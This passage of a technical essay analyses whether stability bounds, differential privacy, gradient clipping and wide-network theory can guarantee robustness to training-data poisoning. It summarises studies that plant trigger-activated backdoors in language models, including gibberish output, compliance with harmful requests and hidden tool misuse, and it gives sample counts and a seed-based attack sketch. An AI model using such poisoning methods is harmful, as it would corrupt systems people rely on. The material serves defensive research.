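Uniform stability is a worst case over clean datasets as well as replacements. In the two-valley example it is 2, and the worst dataset contains only samples of type 0. Such a dataset has probability 2^(−n) if each sample is equally likely to be of either type. A typical dataset has about n/2 samples of type 1, and even one of them is enough to bring SGD to the valley at 1 in a long run with a step size of 1/3. An attacker who can only plant samples of these two types would have to replace all the samples of type 1, about half the dataset, to change the result.

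Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, therefore use on-average stability, which averages over datasets. They draw the training set S and one further sample z from the same source, and form S′ by putting z in place of the i-th sample. On-average stability is the largest value, over the positions i, of

E[ f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z) ]

where the average covers S, z and the algorithm's randomness. This is enough to bound the generalisation gap.

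Kuzborskij and Lampert's nonconvex bound has nearly the same form as that of Hardt and colleagues, but it replaces β with a number that is never larger and can be much smaller. Up to constants and logarithms, this number is the average curvature of the loss at the starting parameters, plus an allowance for how much the curvature can change as SGD moves. The bound also shrinks with the expected test loss of the trained model. SGD is therefore more stable when it starts in a flat region with a low loss, and Kuzborskij and Lampert suggest comparing several starting points before training. Their theorem covers only a single pass through the data.

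They tested the bound on a small convolutional network with 18,000 parameters, trained on MNIST handwritten digits. It was about ten times tighter than the uniform bound, and tighter still when SGD started from pretrained parameters. The comparison is only indicative, because they used c = 0.001, which is larger than their theorem allows. The theorem requires c to be at most 1/β, or about 0.0006 given their estimate of about 1,692 for β, and it adds a second, much stricter condition.

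On-average stability offers no protection against poisoning, because it measures only the effect of replacements drawn from the same source as the training data, and an attacker can choose a sample that the source never produces. Suppose the source in the two-valley example produces only samples of type 0. Replacing one of them with another changes nothing, so the on-average stability is 0, but an attacker who plants one sample of type 1 still changes the expected loss by 2.

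The definition also uses z as both the replacement and the test point, so it measures how much training on a sample reduces the loss on that same sample, but an attacker usually wants to change the prediction on a different input. The definition also averages signed differences in loss, so increases for some datasets can cancel decreases for others.

A useful measure for poisoning would average over clean datasets, which the attacker does not choose, but take the worst case over replacements and test points. Prediction stability comes close, although it also averages over test points.

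Part of Kuzborskij and Lampert's idea could still apply after this change. Only curvature on the clean samples can push the runs further apart than the planted steps themselves do, so low curvature there would help against an attacker too. But the bound would have to cover every region into which a planted sample might steer the run. If the curvature changes by at most ρ per unit of distance, it can rise by up to ρ times the distance that SGD can travel. Kuzborskij and Lampert estimated ρ at about 3,824 and L at about 79 for their network. With c = 0.001, one pass over 50,000 samples could move the parameters by up to 0.9, so the curvature could rise by about 3,400. This is twice their estimate of β, so knowing that the starting point is flat would not improve the bound.

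## Why do the bounds say nothing about deep networks in practice?

For nonconvex losses, the theorem of Hardt and colleagues is informative only if SGD stays close to its starting point, a condition that almost no deep network in use meets. There is good evidence both that the proof overestimates the effect of a planted sample and that a few planted samples can change these networks a lot. The proof lets the difference between two runs grow vastly faster than it does in any experiment. But researchers have also planted working backdoors with a few hundred samples, and any valid bound has to be loose enough to allow for those attacks.

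### Do real training runs meet the assumptions?

The theorem requires step sizes of at most c/t. In practice, people use constant steps, or raise the step size during a short warm-up and then lower it slowly. Even Hardt and colleagues used only constant steps in their experiments on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. A constant step size α over T steps meets the condition with c = αT, and one that falls linearly from α to zero meets it with c = αT/4, but such a large c makes the bound useless. If α = 0.01, T = 50,000 and β = 100, then c = 500 and q = βc = 50,000. The exponent q/(q + 1) is almost 1, so the bound for one planted sample is about T/n, which is the number of passes over the data and makes the bound vacuous after even one pass.

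Most language models train with Adam or a similar adaptive optimiser rather than plain SGD. Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's usual size, so each parameter moves by roughly α per step however small the gradient is. For a billion parameters and α = 0.0001, one step can have a length of about 3, and the Lipschitz constant L no longer limits it. The running estimates also retain a planted sample's influence, so two runs with identical parameters can take different steps on the same clean sample. The proof does not account for this.

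Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a kink at zero. Because of this kink, the loss is not β-smooth for any β. Rounding off the kink solved this problem for the hinge loss, because β only restricts the step size in the convex bound. In the nonconvex bound, β is also in the exponent, so rounding the kink sharply, which makes β large, makes the bound very large.

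Even without kinks, a network with several layers has no finite L or β over its whole parameter space. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and its loss on an input of 1 is (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. The gradient's norm is about 1,400 at w₁ = w₂ = 10 and about 1.4 million at w₁ = w₂ = 100. Confining the parameters to a bounded region makes both constants finite, but probably very large. Measuring them during a clean run gives smaller values, but these don't cover other parameters that training might reach with a planted sample.

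Other departures from the theorem's assumptions matter little. In minibatch training, each step averages the gradients of b samples, so a planted sample's gradient has 1/b the weight but enters b times as many steps. Most classifiers train on cross-entropy loss, which is unbounded, but the proof requires a bound only on the loss used to measure the damage, which can be a different loss.

### Curvature rises to meet the step size

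The growth factor for a step on a clean sample is 1 + αβ. Choosing a small α may not keep it near 1, because the curvature tends to rise to compensate, as Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They trained networks by full-batch gradient descent and tracked the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the average training loss in any direction. It rose to about 2/α and then hovered at or just above that value. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 during a run, the sharpness started rising again and stopped only near 300. The pattern held for many kinds of network, including some with ReLUs and a transformer.

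Extremely small steps avoid this but make training slow. For one image classifier on CIFAR-10, the sharpness would peak at about 2,228 if the steps were infinitesimal, so a run with α below about 0.0009 would never reach the threshold. Training would then take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at α = 0.16.

The average loss cannot curve more sharply than the most sharply curved single-sample loss, so β is at least as large as the sharpness. At the edge of stability αβ is therefore at least about 2, and the worst-case growth is threefold per step, or 3^100 (about 5 × 10^47) after 100 steps. The path-length argument gives a far smaller limit. With α = 0.01 and L = 1, two runs can be at most 2 apart after 100 steps, whatever data they use.

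Full-batch descent also uses the planted sample from the first step, so the proof cannot rely on many steps passing before SGD picks it. Hardt and colleagues write that they cannot prove any reasonable form of stability for this method on nonconvex losses. Momentum makes the problem worse because, as Cohen and colleagues show, the heavy-ball method raises the sharpness threshold to (2 + 2m)/α, or 3.8/α at m = 0.9, and sharpness rises to this level too.

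These measurements are for full-batch training. Under SGD the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, and small batches move training towards regions where it is lower. But even with a smaller αβ, the bound is too large to be useful. At αβ = 0.1, it still allows growth by a factor of about 10^41 over a thousand steps on clean samples.

Threefold growth per step is an overestimate. Along a direction with curvature a, a step multiplies the distance between two runs by |1 − αa|. At a = 2/α this factor is 1, so the distance stays the same. For the distance to triple, the loss would have to curve downwards in some direction as sharply as it curves upwards in the sharpest one. If the downward curvature never exceeds h and the upward curvature never exceeds 2/α, the factor is at most 1 + αh.

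A proof based on h could give a much tighter bound, but h would have to be tiny. With α = 0.01 and 50,000 steps, h must stay below about 0.005 to keep the total growth under a factor of ten.

When the sharpness is slightly above 2/α, small differences along the sharpest direction grow. In one run that Cohen and colleagues examined, the parameters swung back and forth more and more widely until the loss spiked, about 215 steps after the sharpness crossed 2/α. The loss then resumed falling. With a quadratic loss of the same curvature, the run would have diverged, so the changing shape of the loss must have stopped the growth. A proof that represents the shape by a single constant β does not account for this change.

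In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function with the same behaviour and proved why the final sharpness lies just below 2/α. Their analysis follows a single training run, but a bound on poisoning would have to compare a run on clean data with one on poisoned data.

### How far apart do real runs drift?

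In 2016, Hardt and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same random seed on datasets that differed in one randomly chosen sample, and recorded the distance between the networks' parameters every 100 updates. They used convolutional networks on three image collections and a recurrent network on English text. The distance grew more slowly than the number of steps, even where their theory allows exponential growth, and they concluded that their bounds are pessimistic. On ImageNet, the networks ended up much closer together if the differing sample came at the end of each pass through the data instead of the beginning, as the theory predicts.

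These experiments swapped ordinary samples, so they show the drift in a typical case and not what an attacker could achieve. Later work found that even tiny changes can matter if they come early enough. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network during training, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and then trained both on the same samples in the same order. For a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start was enough for the copies to reach solutions separated by a loss barrier, meaning that the training loss rose along the straight line between their parameters.

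One of the changes tested was a small gradient step on an extra batch of training samples, which closely resembles the effect of a planted sample. The same changes had much less effect after the first 0.5% of training, and after the halfway point only changes of about 10% of the network's initial scale still produced a barrier. But in a run of 200 shuffled passes, the first 0.5% is one whole pass, so SGD picks every planted sample during that early period.

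Kwok and colleagues also found no exponential growth of the distance over training. But the convex theory does not explain all their results, even with better constants. Weight decay, which is equivalent to an L2 penalty in plain SGD, made their networks less stable, whereas in the convex theory an L2 penalty pulls the runs together. Adam also reduced stability. Longer warm-up, larger batches and a wider, shallower network improved it, but no setting they tried removed the sensitivity at the start.

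Fine-tuning, in which training continues from an already trained network, was far more stable than training from scratch, but more pretraining did not always help. Among checkpoints of the language model BERT fine-tuned on two language-understanding tasks, the one with the most pretraining produced the largest barriers.

Two networks can behave identically even when their parameters are far apart. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the parameter vector but not the network's outputs. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 also leaves the outputs unchanged. If the neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, this moves the parameters by about 9. Hardt and colleagues point out that slow growth of the distance between parameters is a stricter condition than stability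 requires.

Relabelling of neurons does not seem to explain the butterfly effect, though. Kwok and colleagues searched for a relabelling that would remove the barriers between the two networks, but the barriers remained. The networks' internal representations also differed. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, combining the outputs of two networks helped more when their representations were less alike, which suggests that the networks make different mistakes even if their overall accuracy is similar. In fine-tuned language models, the distance between parameters had little or no correlation with the height of the barrier, so the drift alone is a poor measure of how the models differ.

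A real difference between two paired runs does not prove that uniform stability is poor, because differences can cancel in the average over seeds. If changing the seed would have separated the runs as much as changing the sample did, the average loss on each test point may be almost equal for the two datasets. The proofs cannot give a good bound in that case, because they bound the difference in loss using drift, the distance between the paired runs' parameters.

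An attacker who knows the seed could exploit this sensitivity. If changing one sample changes the label of a target input in 5% of runs, the attacker can privately train about 20 models, each with a different harmless-looking replacement for that sample, and plant a replacement that produced the wrong label. The attacker would have to reproduce the training run exactly, and small variations in a graphics processor's arithmetic might be enough to make the attack fail.

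### Every successful attack is a lower bound

Attacks provide more direct evidence of instability than drift does. Suppose that replacing k samples raises the expected loss on some test point by Δ. Replace the samples one at a time, and let g_j be the expected loss after j replacements. Then

(g_1 − g_0) + (g_2 − g_1) + … + (g_k − g_{k−1}) = Δ

At least one of these k differences must be Δ/k or more. It comes from two datasets that differ in a single sample, so the uniform stability is at least Δ/k. This holds even if the replacement that produces it happens when the dataset already contains hundreds of planted samples, because uniform stability covers every dataset.

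Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

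The paper measures success by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. The chain argument can instead use a loss that is 1 if the model answers a triggered prompt with gibberish and 0 otherwise. If almost all such answers are gibberish at 250 documents and almost none are at 100, the average loss rises from near 0 to near 1 within 150 replacements, so the uniform stability is at least about 1/150, or 0.007. Without assuming anything about the first 100 documents, the lower bound is about 1/250, or 0.004. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training set would contain about 155 million of them, and a stability of 1/n would be about 600,000 times smaller than 0.004.

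Souly and colleagues let the attacker modify a fixed number of training examples, which amounts to replacing them. The argument also applies to an attacker who can only add documents, as long as the clean and poisoned training sets are the same size.

The convex theory makes a near-constant number of poisoned documents less surprising, because its drift limit does not depend on n if the step size and the number of passes stay fixed. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one pass at a constant step size. The poisoned samples taught it to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples hardly changed how many poisoned samples the attack needed.

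Other details of the experiments do not fit a bound that adds up the poisoned samples. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack needed more poisoned samples when they packed many into the same batch. They suspect that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned samples.

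Later studies of fine-tuning also find that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies with the behaviour being planted. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), the planted answers consist of the single word "Sure". The attack's success rate rises sharply above about 50 such samples, for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 samples and models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs intended to plant a hidden tendency to misuse software tools in a model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned samples succeeded, even when those samples made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

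Close to the threshold, whether the *SilentCall* backdoor took hold depended on the training seed. Replacing a single training example might therefore change the outcome for some seeds but not others. Uniform stability measures only the change in the proportion of runs in which the backdoor takes hold.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) showed that backdoors planted in pretraining can survive this training and that larger models are more vulnerable, but its main experiments poisoned 0.1% of the data, a much larger share than Souly and colleagues used.

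If 250 planted documents are enough to make a model produce gibberish, no valid bound for that training procedure can rule out this outcome for 250 or more. A guarantee against ten planted documents might still be possible. The failed attacks with 100 documents are consistent with such a guarantee but cannot prove it.

### Random labels

For networks that can memorise their training data, uniform stability cannot provide a guarantee against even one planted sample. The evidence comes from *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, which did not study poisoning. Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues (2017) trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 training images with random labels. The networks fitted these labels almost perfectly, although there was no pattern to learn. When trained on the true labels, the same kinds of network classified new images well.

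According to the paper, uniform stability depends only on the algorithm, not on the data or labels. It has the same value whether the labels are true or random, so it cannot explain why a network generalises when trained on true labels but not when trained on random ones.

The experiment also gives a lower bound on uniform stability. Let the loss be 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the sample's label. With ten equally likely random labels, the expected test loss is exactly 0.9 whatever the network has learned. If the network has memorised its training labels with high confidence, the training loss is close to 0. The uniform stability is at least as large as the expected gap between the two losses, so it must be at least about 0.9.

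A better proof cannot remove this instability. If one image is left out of the training set, the network can predict its random label only at chance level, so the expected loss on that image rises from about 0 to about 0.9. If the theorem of Hardt and colleagues gives a bound well below 0.9 for this loss, the training run it describes cannot memorise random labels. Running a training procedure on random labels therefore tests whether a uniform stability bound could be informative for it.

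Poisoning one example usually does less harm when the other labels are correct than when they are random. If an attacker relabels one photograph of a cat, thousands of other cat photographs still support the right answer, and the network may label even that photograph correctly. Uniform stability doesn't account for this because it must hold for every dataset, including one with random labels.

Backdoors reduce this advantage, because clean data without the trigger do not contradict what the model learns about the trigger from the planted samples. This may be why adding clean data protected the language models so little.

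## Can clipping, added noise or wide networks make the guarantee useful?

A defender who cannot prove a useful bound for ordinary training can change the training instead. Gradient clipping and weight decay are already common in deep learning, and both affect the constants in the stability bounds. Adding random noise or using a very wide network allows for different proofs.

### Clipping limits the planted steps only

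Gradient clipping shortens every gradient longer than a threshold C to length C and leaves the others unchanged. No step can then be longer than αC, whatever the network, even if an attacker plants an input of length 1,000. Hardt and colleagues point out that this directly bounds the L in their theorems. However, clipping does not change the loss function, so converting parameter drift into a change in loss still requires the loss's own Lipschitz constant.

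Deep learning code usually clips the average gradient of a minibatch, so a planted sample with a huge gradient can determine the direction of the whole step and move the parameters by almost αC. If the defender instead clips each sample's gradient before averaging, a planted sample in a batch of b samples contributes at most αC/b to the step.

Clipping does not limit β, because the curvature can be high where the gradient is small. Near the top of the hill −βw²/2, the slope is below the clipping threshold C, so clipping has no effect and clean steps still multiply the drift by 1 + αβ. Similarly, the two-weight network with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2 fits its sample perfectly at w₁ = 100 and w₂ = 0.01, so the gradient is zero, but the curvature is about 10,000.

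For convex losses, the proof also requires that clipped steps on shared samples don't push the runs apart. This holds for linear models with a single score, such as logistic regression. Their gradient is a multiple of the input x, and clipping only limits the size of that multiple, so the clipped gradient is the gradient of another convex loss. That loss matches the original until its slope reaches the limit, then continues as a straight line. It curves no more sharply than the original, so the proof still works for step sizes α ≤ 2/β.

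Clipping can break the proof for other convex losses. For example, let f(w) = (w₁² + 10w₂²)/2 with step size α = 0.1. A gradient step without clipping reduces the distance between the points (10, 1) and (12, 2) from 2.236 to 1.8. With gradients clipped to length 1, the same step increases the distance to 2.247, because clipping shortens the two gradients by different factors. A classifier with several classes has one score per class, so the argument for a single score does not apply.

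A low clipping threshold also distorts the model's predicted probabilities. Suppose all emails look the same to a filter and 80% of them are spam. Without clipping, logistic regression would eventually predict an 80% probability of spam. With an input of length 1 and a threshold of C = 0.1, it would settle at 97.5%, because clipping reduces the influence of the non-spam emails more than that of the spam. The predicted label would be the same, and the drift limit would be ten times lower.

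### Weight decay would have to exceed β

Any amount of weight decay brings the runs closer together on a convex loss. On a nonconvex loss, weight decay lowers β to β − μ in the growth factor, so it brings the runs closer together only if the decay rate μ exceeds β.

Kuzborskij and Lampert estimated β at about 1,692 for their small MNIST network, while typical decay rates for image classifiers trained by SGD are below 0.001. A network with ten classes has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, when all its parameters are zero. With a decay rate μ of 1,692, the parameter vector that minimises the penalised loss therefore has length at most about 0.05. A network with parameters this small would give nearly the same output for every image.

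Decay this strong can also make training diverge, because it multiplies the parameters by 1 − αμ at each step. If αμ is greater than 2, this factor is below −1, and the parameters grow instead of shrinking. At the edge of stability, β is at least about 2/α, so any μ above β would be too large for the step size.

### Comparing distributions instead of parameters

With random noise, the defender can compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of the positions of two parameter vectors. Suppose the clean and poisoned runs end 0.1 apart, and the defender adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every parameter. The two distributions of models then overlap almost completely, so the probability of any outcome, such as the filter letting a particular email through, differs by at most 4 percentage points.

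For a linear model, adding noise after training does not improve on the margin certificate, because the attacker still has to move the original score past zero to change the label that most of the noisy models predict. The noise also changes some predictions when there is no attack. For example, if an input of length 1 has a score of 0.5, 31% of the noisy models give it the other label.

Noise during training is more useful because it removes the need for a drift bound. When both runs take a step on the same clean sample, they apply the same function to their parameters. Applying the same function to two distributions can't make them easier to tell apart, since anyone trying to distinguish them could have applied it themselves. A step that stretches the distance between the runs tenfold also stretches the earlier noise tenfold. The analysis therefore doesn't need the growth factor 1 + αβ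 or any assumption about curvature.

### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

Differential privacy makes this comparison precise. Its original purpose was to limit how much a published result reveals about any one person's data. A randomised learner A is ε-differentially private if, for all datasets S and S′ that differ in one sample and for every set E of possible models,

Pr[A(S′) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(S) ∈ E]

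The symbols ε and δ have their usual meaning in the privacy literature here, and do not stand for stability or drift.

If an attacker replaces k samples, the defender can apply the inequality k times along a chain of datasets, each with one more planted sample. The result, called group privacy, is that the probability of any outcome grows by a factor of at most e^(kε). The same holds for the opposite outcome, so an outcome with clean probability p has a poisoned probability of at most

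min( e^(kε) p, 1 − e^(−kε)(1 − p) )

Suppose clean training produces a filter that lets a certain phishing email through with probability 0.1%, and ε = 1. Five planted samples can raise this probability to at most about 15%, and six to about 40%. With seven, the first expression exceeds 100% and the second gives a limit of 99.9%, so the guarantee no longer constrains the attacker in practice. If ε is reduced to 0.1, the attacker needs ten times as many samples.

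Because E can be any set of models, the limit applies directly to predicted labels and to inputs with triggers. It is strong for rare outcomes and weak for common ones. With ε = 1, it allows a single planted sample to raise a probability from 27% to 73%. Souly and colleagues needed 250 planted documents for their backdoor. If an outcome has a probability of 0.1% under clean training, ε would have to be below 0.025 to guarantee that 250 planted documents couldn't raise it to 50%.

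Training with Gaussian noise satisfies only a weaker definition, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. After k replacements the limit becomes

e^(kε) p + δ (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

With ε = 1, k = 5 and δ = 0.00001, the extra term is only about 0.1 percentage points.

A learner can resist poisoning well without protecting privacy well. For example, a learner that builds its model from only one randomly picked sample satisfies the weaker definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so k planted samples can change the probability of any outcome by at most k/n. But if the model is a copy of that sample, publishing it exposes one person's data completely.

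### What noisy training costs

Differentially private SGD (DP-SGD) clips each sample's gradient to length C and adds Gaussian noise to the sum over the batch. The calculation is simplest if every step uses the full dataset and the noise has standard deviation σC in each coordinate. Replacing k samples shifts the sum by at most 2kC, which is 2k/σ standard deviations. Over T steps with independent noise, the evidence for distinguishing the two runs grows only with √T. An outcome with clean probability p therefore has a poisoned probability of at most

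Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + 2k√T/σ )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

For T = 1,000 and σ = 632, 10 planted samples can raise a probability of 0.1% to at most 1.8%, 20 samples can raise it to at most 14%, and 30 samples to at most 46%. These limits hold for any network, including one whose loss has no finite L or β.

The guarantee requires a large amount of noise. With 50,000 training samples, the noise in the average gradient has a standard deviation of about 0.013C per parameter. For a network with 18,000 parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 1.7C, while the average clipped gradient is never longer than C. The network may still learn, because over many steps the noise partly cancels while consistent gradients add up. For a billion parameters, the noise vector is about 400C long at each step. Over 1,000 steps, the noise adds up to about 12,600C even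 after partial cancellation, while the gradients can add up to at most 1,000C. Much of this noise may lie in directions that hardly affect predictions, but the defender would probably need far more data or a weaker guarantee. More data helps because the noise in the average gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Noise can also give a better stability bound without a full privacy guarantee. Mou, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning*, analyse stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise with variance 2ατ to each SGD step, where τ is a temperature. For a bounded loss with Lipschitz constant L, they prove a uniform stability of order

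(L/n) √(Σ α_t/τ)

The bound does not depend on the curvature of the loss, and replacing k training examples multiplies it by at most k. But it requires steps small enough that a single gradient's effect is hard to distinguish from the noise.

With L = 1 and the n, α and T of the logistic regression example, this condition allows a τ of about 0.01. The bound is then about 0.02 per planted sample, ignoring constant factors. But each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.014 to every parameter. For 18,000 parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 1.9, while the gradient step has a length of at most 0.01.

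### Attacks on private learners

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used group privacy to bound the effect of poisoning. Their attacker tries to lower the average value of an objective, such as the distance between the trained model and one the attacker wants. If the objective is never negative and the learner is ε-differentially private, changing k samples cannot reduce this average below e^(−kε) times its value without poisoning. With ε = 0.1, halving the average takes at least seven changes. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the bound no longer rules out an average of zero once k is large enough.

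They then attacked private versions of logistic and ridge regression, using SGD to search for the most damaging changes to the training data. The attacker knew the data and the algorithm but not the noise. On a synthetic dataset of 317 points with ε = 0.1, changing ten points had little effect, and the attacks grew stronger as the number of changed points rose to 100.

A more realistic test used records of 310 orthopaedic patients. The attack tried to make the model classify ten similar patients with abnormal spines as normal. It brought the average loss on these wrong labels below 0.69, the loss of a model that gives both labels equal probability.

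The attacks achieved much less than the theory permits. At k = 100 and ε = 0.1, the bound would allow a nonnegative cost to fall by a factor of about 22,000. Ma and colleagues suggest that the bound may be loose because it doesn't take into account how the learner works, or that stronger attacks may exist.

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested DP-SGD as a practical defence in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), even with too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee. They had observed that planted samples tend to produce longer gradients than clean ones, and that these gradients point in different directions. Clipping reduces the difference in length. They call this general approach gradient shaping.

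Hong and colleagues trained linear models, multilayer perceptrons and convolutional networks on image and shopping data. DP-SGD halved the performance loss from random label flipping and stopped a targeted attack that used one planted sample. Targeted attacks with several planted samples still worked but needed more samples. DP-SGD did little against a strong indiscriminate attack, which they consider unrealistic. Without a meaningful ε, these results show how well the defence works against the tested attacks but don't guarantee protection against others.

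*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski et al., 2020) also uses the connection in reverse, using new poisoning attacks to measure how private DP-SGD is in practice. Under pure differential privacy, if k planted samples raise the probability of an outcome from p to p′, then ε must be at least ln(p′/p)/k.

### Tighter certificates from the same noise

Later work has tightened the privacy accounting. According to Rose and Oprea's *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), Liu and colleagues used a better group-privacy analysis of DP-SGD with random batches in 2023 to extend the approach of Ma and colleagues from overall accuracy to individual predictions.

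*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) attributes the looseness of earlier certificates to their coarse summaries of privacy, such as a single pair (ε, δ). It instead uses the privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. Suppose there are two labels, and clean training produces a model that predicts the more likely one with probability p. If δ(ε) is the profile for the attacker's whole budget, that label stays the more likely one whenever

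e^(−ε) (p − δ(ε)) > 1/2 for some ε

The defender can choose the most favourable ε for each prediction. For DP-SGD, the method also treats added and deleted samples separately, which tightens the result. With noise added to the test input, it covers backdoors whose triggers change the input by a limited distance, and the experiments certify predictions on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Estimating p requires running the noisy training many times, and the certified label is the majority prediction of the resulting models.

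Rose and Oprea add noise to the data instead of the gradients. They train on random subsamples with noisy features and labels, so the certificate works with any training algorithm. The attacker's budget separately limits the number of altered samples, the size of the changes to features and labels, and the size of the trigger.

### Very wide networks

A very wide network can learn while each of its weights barely moves. If the steps are small, it behaves almost like a linear model whose features are the gradients of the untrained network. Its loss is nearly convex in the weights, which avoids much of the amplification in the general nonconvex bound.

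Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021), in *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, use this approximation to prove that SGD can withstand some poisoning. They first consider convex losses and bound the poisoned model's expected loss directly, without comparing it with a clean run. Let D be the largest parameter norm and ζ_t the change that poisoning makes to the gradient at step t. Besides a term that shrinks as 1/√T, poisoning adds at most

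(2D/T) Σ ‖ζ_t‖

to the loss. If no gradient is longer than G, k planted samples in a single pass over n samples add at most 4DGk/n. For D = 5, G = 1 and 100 planted samples among a million, this is 0.002. The bound concerns the average loss on clean test data, so it does not protect any particular prediction. Wang and colleagues also show that no algorithm can improve on the rate.

The neural network has two layers with ReLU activations and m hidden neurons. SGD trains only the first layer, in one pass, on inputs of length 1. The main assumption is that the linear model for an infinitely wide network can separate almost all clean data with a margin of at least γ. The theorems cover three kinds of poisoning. In the table, d is the number of input features and S is the sum of the lengths of all changes to the inputs. The table omits constants and logarithms.

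| Poisoning | Main conditions | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to inputs with a small total | Each change at most γ/√d, and m between 1/γ⁸ and n/(γ⁴S²) | 1/(γ²√n) |
| Tiny changes to any number of inputs | Each change at most about 1/√(md), and m at least 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²n) |
| Random label flips | About √n flips in total, and m at least 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²√n) |

The width m has an upper limit because changing an input can change the network's loss by an amount that grows with √m. Averaged over the training set, the effect is of order S√m/n. Keeping this below the error rate of 1/(γ²√n) requires m to be at most n/(γ⁴S²). The other two theorems also limit the width indirectly, because a wider network tolerates less poisoning.

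For n = 60,000, γ = 0.5 and S = 10, the allowed widths run from about 260 to 9,600 neurons, ignoring the omitted factors. No width is allowed once S reaches about 61. With γ = 0.1, the network would need at least 100 million neurons, and S could not exceed about 2.4.

These theorems do not cover an attacker who plants arbitrary samples. For 784-pixel MNIST images and γ = 0.5, the first theorem limits each change to a length of about 0.02, again ignoring the omitted factors. This is far too small to replace one image with another. The label flips are random, so the attacker cannot concentrate them on a target. A model with low average error can still contain a backdoor, since ordinary test data contain no triggers.

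In experiments by Wang and colleagues, linear models trained on 500 to 60,000 MNIST images became much less accurate once the corruption budget passed about 250, close to the square root of 60,000. The researchers also trained convolutional networks with widths from 10 to 100,000 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Wider networks were always more accurate on clean data, but on poisoned data accuracy rose with width, levelled off and then fell.

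The theory does not explain this fall, because its upper limit on width is part of a sufficient condition, and networks wider than that need not fail. Wang and colleagues leave open what causes the fall and whether it is specific to width or occurs in very large networks generally. Rose and Oprea cite later work by Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) and Gosch and colleagues (2026) that combines the linear approximation with linear programming to certify graph neural networks and support vector machines against poisoning and backdoors.

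## How do stability bounds compare with bounds computed from the actual data and model?

A stability bound must hold for every dataset, so it can't be smaller than the damage an attacker could do to the most vulnerable one. A defender who has the data can instead follow a single training run and calculate, after each step, a region that contains every parameter vector the attacker could have produced by then. If every parameter vector in the final region, called an enclosure, gives an input the same label, no attack within the budget can change that label.

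### Enclosing a training run

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, keep a lower and an upper limit for each parameter of a neural network. Both limits start at the parameter's initial value. At each step, the method computes the range of each sample's gradient over all parameter values within the limits, and how much further the attacker could push the gradient by changing that sample. It then assumes that the attacker changes the most damaging samples the budget allows, and widens the limits enough to cover the result.

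Computing the bound from the actual data and model requires neither convexity nor fixed constants L and β, and it also works for training with momentum or Adam. The clean and poisoned runs must share their initial parameters, sample order and step sizes, but the attacker may know all of these. If the attacker can change each sample only slightly, the defender can train as usual. If the attacker can replace samples arbitrarily, their gradients could be arbitrarily large, so the defender has to clip every coordinate of each sample's gradient to a fixed range.

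The budget applies to each batch separately. A certificate against 100 changed samples per batch covers any attacker who changes up to 100 samples in the whole dataset, since no batch can contain more than 100 of them. But the calculation allows for a much stronger attacker, who changes 100 samples in every batch. With batches of one sample, as in basic SGD, it would have to allow for a planted sample at every step. The method therefore works best with large batches.

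The defender can compute the enclosure from data that may already be poisoned, as with the margin certificate. If the attacker stayed within the budget, the enclosure also contains the model trained on clean data.

### One loss, two bounds

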